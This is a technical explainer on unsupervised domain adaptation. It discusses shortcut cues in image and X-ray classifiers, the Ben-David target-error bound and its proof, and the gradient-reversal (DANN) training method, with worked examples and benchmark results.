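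With the best of the encoders trained on captions, the classifier identified the compression, sharpening and resizing settings on ImageNet more than 80% of the time. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six settings, and 33% for sharpening and resizing, which had three each. The encoders trained on unlabelled images generally kept the fewest traces of this processing.

The features also contained information about the camera. The researchers tested this on photographs from Flickr, with different photographers in the training and test sets, and covered 95% of each image so that its content would reveal little about the camera. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Features from every encoder trained on captions predicted the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy, and those from a few encoders exceeded 30%.

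To test whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the training images with the most similar features, and varied which training images had been processed the same way as the test image. Accuracy could change considerably when only the images of the correct class, or only those of the wrong classes, shared the test image's processing, especially with compression and with encoders trained on captions. But when all the training images were processed with one setting and the test image with another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when they all matched.

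That last arrangement is the closest to domain adaptation, and the traces did little harm in it. They did damage when they were correlated with the class. The method may even overstate the harm, because comparing whole feature vectors includes the traces, whereas a trained final layer can learn to ignore them. However, a change of compression is much milder than a change from photographs to drawings.

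Cameras had a similar effect in a search task. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the features of one photograph to search for its partner. An encoder could find the partner almost every time when the other candidates came from the partner's type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the query's type. In the failed searches, the query's features were closer to those of a different object taken with a similar camera than to those of the same object taken with the other type.

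Training a CLIP-style encoder with random changes to colour and sharpness made the processing traces much harder to detect than training without them, and greatly reduced the traces' influence on class predictions. This fits the idea that the traces caused the harm, although the random changes may also have improved the features in other ways.

### Hospitals as a shortcut

Chest X-rays allow a more direct test, because researchers can control how well the hospital predicts the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the hospital system was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It often used a metal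 token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so a network could gain a lot by recognizing the hospital. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone.

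The researchers then drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. About 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how the cases were split between the hospitals. The networks trained on them had these AUCs:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
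| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the first and last rows. The researchers changed only where the cases came from, so the higher scores on the same two hospitals are good evidence that the networks were using the hospital, or something closely tied to it.

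The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker. The scores there fall as the imbalance grows, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the network in the last row (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

A network trained at a single hospital could not learn this shortcut, because the hospital would be the same for every image, like m in the first worked example. But one hospital can contain several domains. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The departments used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. A network trained on Mount Sinai as one source domain could therefore still learn to use the scanner to predict pneumonia.

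### Animals in unfamiliar places

Wildlife cameras stay in one spot, so their backgrounds hardly change. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest and tested it at those locations and at nine new ones with the same species in the same region. On whole images, the error rate was 19.1% at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. When they cropped the images to the animal before training and testing, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%.

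Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background contributed to it. But the classifier still made more than twice as many mistakes at new locations as at familiar ones, a ratio that cropping did not improve. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the background, because cropping enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognize anywhere, and leaves in differences of lighting, angle and flash. The mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so a change in class proportions probably does not explain the gap.

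More photographs from the same places helped little. Accuracy on cropped images from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also tried adversarial alignment across several locations and saw no improvement over the baseline, though they give no figures.

### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the Waterbirds dataset to separate the information in a network's features from the information its predictions depend on. The images show land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They varied how often bird and background matched in training, then tested the networks on the usual images and on images of the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives each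 network's accuracy on its worst group of images, such as water birds on land.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, and it relied heavily on the background. But with the background removed, it recognized the birds almost as well as the other networks did. The problem was in how it combined information about the bird with information about the background.

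Replacing only the final layer fixed most of the failure. On the standard version of Waterbirds, researchers froze the features and trained a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the original mix of groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a task of recognizing blond hair, where only 1% of the training images showed blond men, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

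These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have already taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label in training, networks did not use the harder object and got 0% right on the worst group. The features still held enough information for a new final layer to do well when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing. When it showed a photograph of a car or truck, the features did seem to lack what the task needed. But if the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new layer did well on cars and trucks too.

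In Waterbirds the background is a cue like b and does not mark a separate domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar experiment on benchmarks with real domain differences. They trained networks on several source domains, froze the features, trained a new final layer on labelled images from the sources and the target together, and tested it on other images from the target. This beat the best existing methods by around 10–15%. It usually came close to training the whole network with the target included, although on a few domains it fell about 5% short.

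The same procedure did not work reliably on the pretrained features from before the network had trained on the source domains, so that training must have added something useful for the target. This is evidence against the explanation that a network has so many features that a linear layer can do almost anything with them. The new layer also could not have succeeded just by reversing a cue like b, because it had to fit the source domains too. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the failure on these benchmarks.

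It is less clear that the old final layer relied on domain information, because it could also have relied on a cue that changed its relation to the class. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a relevant method, which adjusts for differences between domains without changing the feature extractor. It whitens each domain's features, which means rescaling them to have the same spread in every direction. It also requires that the average features of each training domain favour no class. In the first worked example, applying this requirement to a domain with m = 1 would force w to be 0.

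This method matched or outperformed earlier ones on the same features, and did worse when the researchers left out either step. That suggests simple differences in the average and spread of the features cause some of the errors. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening also helps linear classifiers resist misleading cues.

Later work suggests that last-layer retraining is less generally effective than it first appeared. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why it had seemed to work even when the new images had the same imbalance as the training set. They found that it works mainly when the new images are better balanced, for example with more water birds on land, and that it gave no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was unchanged. Retraining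 the final layer requires data that show which cue is unreliable, and unsupervised adaptation has no target labels to provide this information.

The last-layer features are not always adequate either. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst group in several benchmarks.

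### Removing domain information or adding class information

The causal claim is best supported where a cue tied to the domain or the background also predicts the class in the training data. Networks use such cues, and in Waterbirds they clearly fail when the relation changes. The usual adaptation problem is different, because if every source image is a photograph, being a photograph predicts nothing about the class and the network has no reason to learn to use it. Errors could still come from an arbitrary weight like w = 3, but none of these experiments shows how often they do. A direct test would remove only the domain information from a trained network's features, leave the class information and the final layer unchanged, and measure accuracy on the target. Whitening comes closest to this test, but it also changes the class information.

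A result from text classification is also awkward for the idea that domain information causes the failure, because features that revealed more about the domain transferred better. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2012) reports this for Amazon reviews, where the task is to decide whether a review is positive and the domains are types of product. A denoising autoencoder learns features by filling in words that have been deleted at random. It needs no labels, so it can learn from reviews in every domain. A classifier trained only on book reviews can't learn to use a phrase like "energy efficient", because the phrase doesn't appear in them. The autoencoder can link it to words such as "good", which appear in the same kitchen reviews and which the classifier has learned to use.

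Across 380 pairs of source and target products, these features reduced the average error from 13.9% to 10.3%. But a linear classifier trained to tell the domains apart also did so more easily with these features than with the original word counts. Chen and colleagues explain that the autoencoder produces better features in general, which help with both tasks. For example, it might connect "dvd player" with "blue ray", which helps identify what a customer bought much more than whether they are happy with it.

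Ganin and colleagues confirmed that the domains were easier to tell apart with the autoencoder's features. Applying adversarial alignment to those features then made the domains much harder to distinguish. Averaged over twelve pairs of products, an ordinary network got 76.1% right with the original word counts and 80.3% with the autoencoder's features. Alignment added 0.2 percentage points with the word counts and about 1 point with the autoencoder's features. Removing domain information therefore helped somewhat here, but better features had helped about four times as much, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart.

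## The error bound that motivates domain-invariant features

The argument for removing domain information rests largely on a theorem that bounds a classifier's error on the target domain. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave a first version, but most later work uses the one in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). This bound is the sum of three terms: the source error, a measure of how much the domains differ, and the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves on both domains. Researchers can estimate the first two without target labels, which is why the theorem suggested a way to train networks.

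### Measuring how far apart two domains are

The theorem concerns classifiers with two answers, 1 and 0, such as "horse" and "dog". Let H be the set of classifiers the learner chooses from, for example all the linear final layers that could follow a given feature extractor. For a classifier h, the error ε_S(h) is the probability that h mislabels a random source image, and ε_T(h) is the same probability for a random target image.

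One way to compare two domains would be to look for the set of images whose probability differs most between them. In the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons against this. No finite sample is enough to estimate that difference accurately for arbitrary distributions, and the measure also counts differences that no classifier in H could respond to. They use the H-divergence instead, which considers only the sets of images that classifiers in H can pick out. Each classifier answers 1 for some share of the source images and some share of the target images. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares:

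d_H(S, T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|, over all h in H.

Here "sup" means the largest gap, or the value the gaps approach if no classifier reaches it. The divergence is 0 when every classifier in H outputs 1 equally often in both domains. It is 2 when some classifier outputs 1 for every image from one domain and for none from the other.

The divergence between two domains depends on how many classifiers H contains, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If H contains only the two classifiers that give every image the same label, the divergence between any two domains is 0. If H contains every possible classifier, the divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are the same.

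The theorem itself uses a variant based on disagreements. For any two classifiers h and h′ in H, one can define a function that gives 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. The set of all such functions is the symmetric difference class, HΔH, and its divergence is

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all h and h′ in H.

Papers differ on the factor of 2. Ben-David and colleagues include it in both definitions. Zhao and colleagues leave it out as inessential but still multiply the divergence by ½ when they restate the bound. With their definition, the multiplier should be 1.

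The two divergences can differ greatly. In the earlier example, s always matches the class, while the grass cue b matches it in 90% of source images but only 10% of target images. Let H contain four classifiers, which predict the class from s, from b, or from the opposite of either. Each predicts "horse" for half the images in each domain, so d_H is 0. But the predictions from s and b differ on 10% of source images and 90% of target images, so d_HΔH is 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6.

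### The bound and its proof

For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the joint error. It is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) that any single classifier h′ in H achieves. Call the classifier that achieves it h*, and write ε_S(h, h*) and ε_T(h, h*) for the probabilities that h and h* disagree on a source image and on a target image. The proof has three steps, and the first and third are cases of the triangle inequality:

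1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. Therefore ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. Both classifiers belong to H, so their rate of disagreement can differ between the domains by at most half the divergence. Therefore ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Therefore ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

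Combining the steps gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*),

and the last two terms add up to λ. The full theorem adds a term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, and it then holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The second step connects the target to the source. It needs no labels, because counting how often two classifiers disagree requires only unlabelled images. Target labels are needed only to measure the error of h* in the first step.

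In the example, the classifier that predicts from grass has a source error of 0.1. Half the divergence is 0.8, and λ is 0 because the classifier that uses s makes no mistakes in either domain. The bound for the grass classifier is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9, which equals its target error. For the classifier that uses s, the bound is 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, although its target error is 0. The divergence is the same for both because it depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, regardless of which classifier the learner has chosen.

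The 2006 version of the bound has d_H in place of ½ d_HΔH. Its proof wrongly assumes that d_H limits how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change across domains. The images on which they disagree need not form a set that any one classifier in H can pick out. In the example, d_H is 0, so the 2006 formula would limit the grass classifier's target error to 10%, but the actual error is 90%. The 2010 version avoids this problem by defining the divergence in terms of disagreements between classifiers. Ganin and colleagues quote the 2006 version when they introduce their method.

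### The proxy A-distance

Training a domain classifier gives an estimate of the H-divergence. Suppose the classifier labels a share p of the source images and a share q of the target images as "target". With equal numbers of images from each domain, its error is e = ½(p + 1 − q), so q − p = 1 − 2e. The H-divergence is twice the largest such gap over the classifiers in H, so the estimate is 2(1 − 2e) for the classifier with the lowest error.

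Finding the best one is computationally intractable even when H contains only linear classifiers. Researchers therefore train a domain classifier in the ordinary way and put its error into the formula. The result is the proxy A-distance, after an older name for this kind of divergence:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e).

If the domain classifier does no better than guessing, its error rate e is 0.5 and the proxy is 0. The proxy is 1.6 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and 2 if it is never wrong. Ganin and colleagues train the classifier on part of the pooled data from both domains and measure e on the rest.

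In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues used the proxy to compare three sets of features for labelling words by part of speech, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. The first was the original set of about 3 million yes-or-no features describing each word and its context. The second reduced these to 200 numbers by random projection, which computes each number as a randomly weighted sum of the original features. The third also had 200 numbers, but came from structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur with a few features common in both domains.

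| Features | Training loss on the source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

These distances mean that the domain classifier was wrong about 5% of the time with the original features and about 45% of the time with either of the other sets. The random projection made the domains hard to tell apart but also lost much of the information about parts of speech, and it had by far the highest target error. This is consistent with the theorem, because the source error is a separate term in the bound. The features from structural correspondence learning had the lowest target error, but it was less than 4 percentage points below the error with the original features, even though half the proxy fell by 0.79.

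The proxy only approximates the divergence in the theorem, and it tends to be too low. A trained domain classifier from H makes at least as many mistakes on the sample as the best one in H, so the proxy underestimates d_H. For linear classifiers, d_H is also no larger than d_HΔH. Substituting the proxy into the bound therefore gives no guarantee, because a guarantee needs a value at least as large as the true divergence.

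In the grass example, a linear domain classifier that uses both s and b is wrong at least 30% of the time, which gives a proxy of 0.8. Putting half of that into the bound gives 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5, which is below the image classifier's target error of 0.9. The domain classifier that checks whether s and b agree has a proxy of 1.6, which gives the correct bound of 0.9.

### From the bound to a training method

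The theorem applies to whatever inputs the classifiers in H receive. If H contains the possible final layers of a network, the inputs are the features, and training can change them. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5% and a domain classifier is wrong on 10% of the images. Suppose also that the best single final layer for both domains would be wrong on 2% of source images and 4% of target images, so that λ is 0.06. With the proxy in place of the divergence, the bound is

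0.05 + ½ × 1.6 + 0.06 = 0.91.

This is useless as a guarantee, since guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time. Now suppose further training changes the features until the domain classifier is wrong on 45% of the images. The proxy falls to 0.2. If the other two terms stay the same, the bound becomes

0.05 + ½ × 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.21.

In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues proposed learning features that directly minimise a combination of the source error and the divergence, instead of choosing features by rules of thumb. Estimating the source error requires labels only for source images, and estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled images from both domains. Ganin and colleagues later implemented this proposal with an adversarial method.

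The reasoning can fail because lowering an upper bound on the error may not lower the error, and because the other terms in the bound may change.

### How loose the bound is

The classifier that uses s never makes a mistake on the target, even though its bound is 0.8, so aligning the features could lower the bound but not improve the classifier. The theorem only limits how high the target error can be at a given divergence, and the actual error may be anywhere below that limit. The theorem is therefore consistent with the result on Amazon reviews, where a denoising autoencoder made the domains easier to tell apart and also reduced the target error.

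The bound is often too large to guarantee anything. In their 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues also tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½. The researchers warned against reading their figures as estimates of the true error, but more distant sources led to higher target errors. They also left out the term for finite samples because they had many unlabelled reviews. With their 1,600 word features and 6,000 reviews from each domain, that term would be about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

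The distances between image domains are also large. *PAS* (2026) lists proxy A-distances of 1.64 to 1.82 between pairs of domains in DomainNet, using features from ResNet-101, a pretrained network. Half the distance is therefore at least 0.82, while the average target error after adaptation was between 42% and 61%. Closer pairs tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation across the 12 source-target combinations was only 0.50. With ViT-Base, a newer network, it was 0.18.

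The correlation is weak partly because the distance between two domains is the same in both directions, while accuracy depends on which domain is the source. With ResNet-101, accuracy was 55.3% when the source was sketches and the target was photographs, but 41.0% in the other direction. Some of this difference may be because sketches are harder to classify.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) examines 25 published bounds, including both by Ben-David and colleagues. None of the papers that introduced these bounds had computed the value of the whole bound. For 22 of the bounds, at least one term was impossible to estimate from the available data, even under favourable assumptions.

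Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for neural networks on two fairly easy tasks. They left out the Ben-David bound because its divergence is intractable for such networks. One task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, where both domains had plain and coloured backgrounds but in different proportions. The other used chest X-rays. With the standard way of accounting for finite samples, all four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks.

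Setting aside part of the training data to tighten the bounds made some of them informative. The tightest bound that did not need target labels relied on weighting the source images, so it applies only when the source and target domains overlap.

### The joint error

Estimating λ requires labelled target images, because its definition includes the error of h* on the target. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues noted that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for the Amazon reviews, since a single classifier that gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights should work for most products.

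In their 2006 paper, they acknowledged that λ can be large even when some classifier in H fits the source perfectly, but they believed this would not happen in realistic problems if H was rich enough. In ordinary learning, a badly chosen H can be detected from the training data, because even its best classifier makes many errors on a large training set. In adaptation, the source error can be low and the problem can go undetected until someone labels target images.

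Changing the features can also raise λ. In the grass example, a feature extractor that kept b and discarded s would reduce the divergence from 1.6 to 0. But λ would rise from 0 to 1, because the source and target errors of any classifier that uses only b add up to 1. For the grass classifier, the sum of the two terms a learner can estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but the full bound would rise from 0.9 to 1.1. Zhao and colleagues construct another case in which perfect alignment raises λ from 0 to 1.

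Researchers have used benchmarks to test whether something similar happens in real networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, found that adversarial alignment made the classes harder to separate using the features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same study also found a much higher λ with features from Ganin and colleagues' method than with those from an ordinary pretrained network. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) also reports that the method increased λ. One possible reason, suggested in *Transferable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019), is that suppressing domain-specific variation distorts the original features.

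These measurements undermine the assumption that λ stays constant while training shrinks the divergence. They do not show that alignment raises target error overall, since the fall in divergence may outweigh the rise in λ. Some later work still disregards λ. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges that it is unclear how much λ grows in practice, then assumes that it remains small. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), a paper on spatial reasoning in models that process images and text, drops λ on the grounds that larger models and more data should eventually make it negligible. That argument concerns what a powerful model could do with the full input, so it would not apply to features from which alignment had already removed useful information.

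Park and colleagues tried to avoid λ by deriving a different bound. It replaces λ with twice the error of the chosen classifier on an equal mixture of the two domains, and halves the weight on the divergence. Measuring that error still requires target labels. They use predicted labels instead, which adds the error of those predictions to the bound as another unknown term.

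## Gradient reversal and its first results

To lower the divergence in the bound during training, a network needs a running measure of how much its source and target features differ, which a domain classifier trained alongside it can provide. Two groups proposed this in 2014. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, by Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, used a network with one hidden layer, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, by Ganin and Lempitsky, used deep networks for images. The groups then combined their work in the paper by Ganin and colleagues, where they call the method a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN.

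Ajakan and colleagues first tried the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) on points in a plane. The source data formed two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each, one for each class. The target data had the same shape rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified some of the rotated points. A DANN of the same size classified every point in both domains correctly.

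### Three parts and two losses

A DANN has a feature extractor, a label predictor that outputs a probability for each class, and a domain classifier. The domain classifier receives the same features as the label predictor and outputs q, the estimated probability that the image comes from the target domain.

Each part needs a loss, a number that is small when its outputs are right. The label loss for a source image is −ln of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The domain loss is −ln q for a target image and −ln(1 − q) for a source image. Target images have no class labels, so they affect only the domain loss.

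Write L_y for the average label loss over the source images, and L_d for the average domain loss over the source images plus the average over the target images. The three parts have weights θ_f (feature extractor), θ_y (label predictor) and θ_d (domain classifier). The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d),

where λ sets how much alignment counts against classification. Training looks for a saddle point of E. At such a point, no change to θ_f and θ_y can make E smaller while θ_d stays fixed, and no change to θ_d can make E larger while the other weights stay fixed. Since L_d has a minus sign, making E large over θ_d means making the domain classifier as accurate as possible.

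If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the best domain classifier outputs q = 0.5 for every image. Its loss is then ln 2 on each domain, so L_d is about 1.39. A domain classifier that has learned nothing can produce the same loss, so a value of 1.39 during training doesn't prove that the features are aligned.

With learning rate μ, each training step changes the weights as follows:

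θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The label predictor and the domain classifier each follow ordinary gradient descent on their own loss. The feature extractor follows gradient descent on the label loss but gradient ascent on the domain loss. Ajakan and colleagues wrote out these steps by hand for their small network, using one source example and one target example at a time. They considered training the domain classifier fully before each change to the features, but found that updating it by a single step each time worked well enough.

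### The gradient reversal layer

Deep learning software automatically computes the gradients of a single loss, working backwards through the layers, and adjusts every weight to lower that loss. This doesn't suit the search for a saddle point. If a programmer subtracted the domain loss from the label loss and minimized the result, the feature extractor would receive the right gradient, but the domain classifier would learn to give wrong answers.

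Ganin and Lempitsky solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer, R, placed between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It follows one rule on the way forward and another on the way back:

forward: R(f) = f

backward: dR/df = −λI,

where I is the identity matrix. No real function satisfies both equations, since the derivative of a function that returns its input is I. Software can still implement the layer, because it lets programmers define the two directions separately. The layer has no weights of its own.

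With the layer in place, the program minimizes L_y + L_d over all the weights. The papers differ on the sign, which matters to anyone implementing the method from them. Ganin and Lempitsky use a plus sign, but the corresponding formula in the paper by Ganin and colleagues includes the reversal layer and also puts −λ before the domain loss. Taken literally, that formula would reverse the gradient twice for the feature extractor and once for the domain classifier, which is wrong for both.

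The whole procedure is short:

```
for each training step, with p = fraction of training completed:
    lam = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1
    xs, ys = 64 source images and their labels
    xt = 64 target images
    fs, ft = extractor(xs), extractor(xt)

    label_loss = mean(-log(probability of ys from label_predictor(fs)))
    qs = domain_classifier(reverse(fs, lam))
    qt = domain_classifier(reverse(ft, lam))
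    domain_loss = mean(-log(1 - qs)) + mean(-log(qt))

    compute gradients of label_loss + domain_loss
    take one descent step on all three sets of weights

reverse(f, lam):
    forward:  return f
    backward: return -lam * incoming_gradient
```

Because the images are split evenly between source and target, a domain classifier that doesn't use the features can do no better than chance. After training, the user discards the domain classifier and keeps the other two parts, so the adapted network is no larger or slower than an unadapted one.

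In most of the image experiments, the domain classifier had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. When MNIST was the source, it had one hidden layer of 100 units, to save time. Ganin and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and say tuning them might improve the results. To match the bound, the domain classifier should be able to pick out the images on which any two label predictors disagree, so it needs to be a more flexible network than the label predictor.

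### One backward pass

Suppose the features are a single number f and the domain classifier computes q = 1/(1 + exp(−wf)), where w is its only weight. A target image has f = 1, and w is 2.

1. On the way forward, the reversal layer passes on f = 1. The score wf is 2, so q is 0.881. The domain classifier is fairly confident that this is a target image, and its loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127.
2. On the way back, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is q − 1 = −0.119. Multiplying by w gives the gradient with respect to f, which is −0.238.
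3. With a strength of λ = 0.5, the reversal layer multiplies −0.238 by −0.5 and sends +0.119 to the feature extractor.
4. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers f. A learning rate of 0.1, applied directly to f, would take it from 1 to 0.988. With w unchanged, q would fall from 0.881 to 0.878, which makes the domain slightly harder to guess.

Without the reversal, the gradient of −0.238 would have raised f and made the domain easier to guess. The gradient for w is (q − 1)f = −0.119. It doesn't pass through the reversal layer, so the same step raises w from 2 to 2.012 and makes the domain classifier more confident. In a real network, the feature extractor can't change one image's features independently, because all images share its weights and the label loss also affects those weights.

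If w stayed fixed, the reversed gradient would keep lowering f past 0, where q is 0.5, until the domain classifier classified the image as a source image. If all the target images moved like this, the features would still identify the domain, but the classifier's answers would be swapped. Continuing to train the domain classifier prevents this, because w becomes negative once target images tend to have lower f than source images.

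The reversed gradient can also become too weak to be useful. If w were 7 instead of 2, q would be 0.999 and the gradient on f would be only −0.006. The feature extractor therefore receives little guidance when the domains are easiest to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a loss that gives stronger gradients here but saw no significant improvement.

### The strength schedule and stability

In the image experiments, λ depended on p, the fraction of training completed:

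λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1.

This schedule sets λ to 0 at the start of training, 0.46 after a tenth of it, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier begins with random weights, so its first gradients push the features in directions unrelated to the difference between the domains. Starting at zero gives the domain classifier time to learn before it affects the features. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trains at full strength throughout, so λ belongs inside the reversal layer and not in front of the domain loss.

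Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10, and software may use another value. By default, dalib, a library for the PyTorch framework, sets it to 1 and measures progress against 1,000 steps. With those defaults, λ reaches only 0.46 after 1,000 steps, whereas the published schedule would reach almost exactly 1.

The learning rate fell from 0.01 to about 0.0017 during training. The researchers chose this schedule to help training converge and to keep the error on the source domain low, so the choice did not depend on target labels.

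Ganin and colleagues state that gradient descent with the reversal layer converges to a saddle point. This is not true for every learning rate. Suppose every source image has a feature of 0 and every target image has a feature f, with f and w both close to 0. The loss on a target image is then about 0.693 − wf/2. With λ = 1, a training step raises w by μf/2 and lowers f by μw/2, so

new (f² + w²) = (1 + μ²/4) × old (f² + w²).

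The pair circles the balance point f = w = 0 and slowly drifts away from it. Other parts of the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, can pull the pair back towards that point, and training then converges if the learning rate is small enough.

In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for training that starts near a suitable balance point. The more strongly the weights circle that point relative to the pull toward it, the lower the learning rate has to be. They replaced gradient descent with a method that takes a trial step, computes the gradient again there and uses the average of the two gradients. This let them use a higher learning rate, and DANN's accuracy on VisDA rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. Training took less than twice as long for the same number of steps.

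### Accuracy on digits, signs and office objects

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on four pairs of domains with small images. Besides MNIST, MNIST-M and SVHN, they used two synthetic sources. One contained about 500,000 images of numbers in Windows fonts, with varied positions, colours and blur. The other contained 100,000 images of traffic signs of 43 types, and its target was GTSRB, which contains photographs of German signs. The table also includes the hardest of their three tests on Office-31, with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam shots as the target.

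| Source and target | Source-only | DANN | Trained on target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 55.8% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 79.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 42.6% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46.4% |
| Amazon to Webcam | 64.2% | 73.0% | not reported | not reported |

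For MNIST-M, the paper reports that 52.9% of the gap was closed, but the share calculated from its accuracies is 55.8%. The other three shares are consistent with the accuracies.

DANN improved accuracy in all five tests, by between 4 and 24 percentage points. The smallest gain, on synthetic numbers, closed the largest share of the gap between the source-only model and the upper reference point. That gap was small to begin with because the researchers had chosen the variation in the synthetic images by hand to resemble SVHN.

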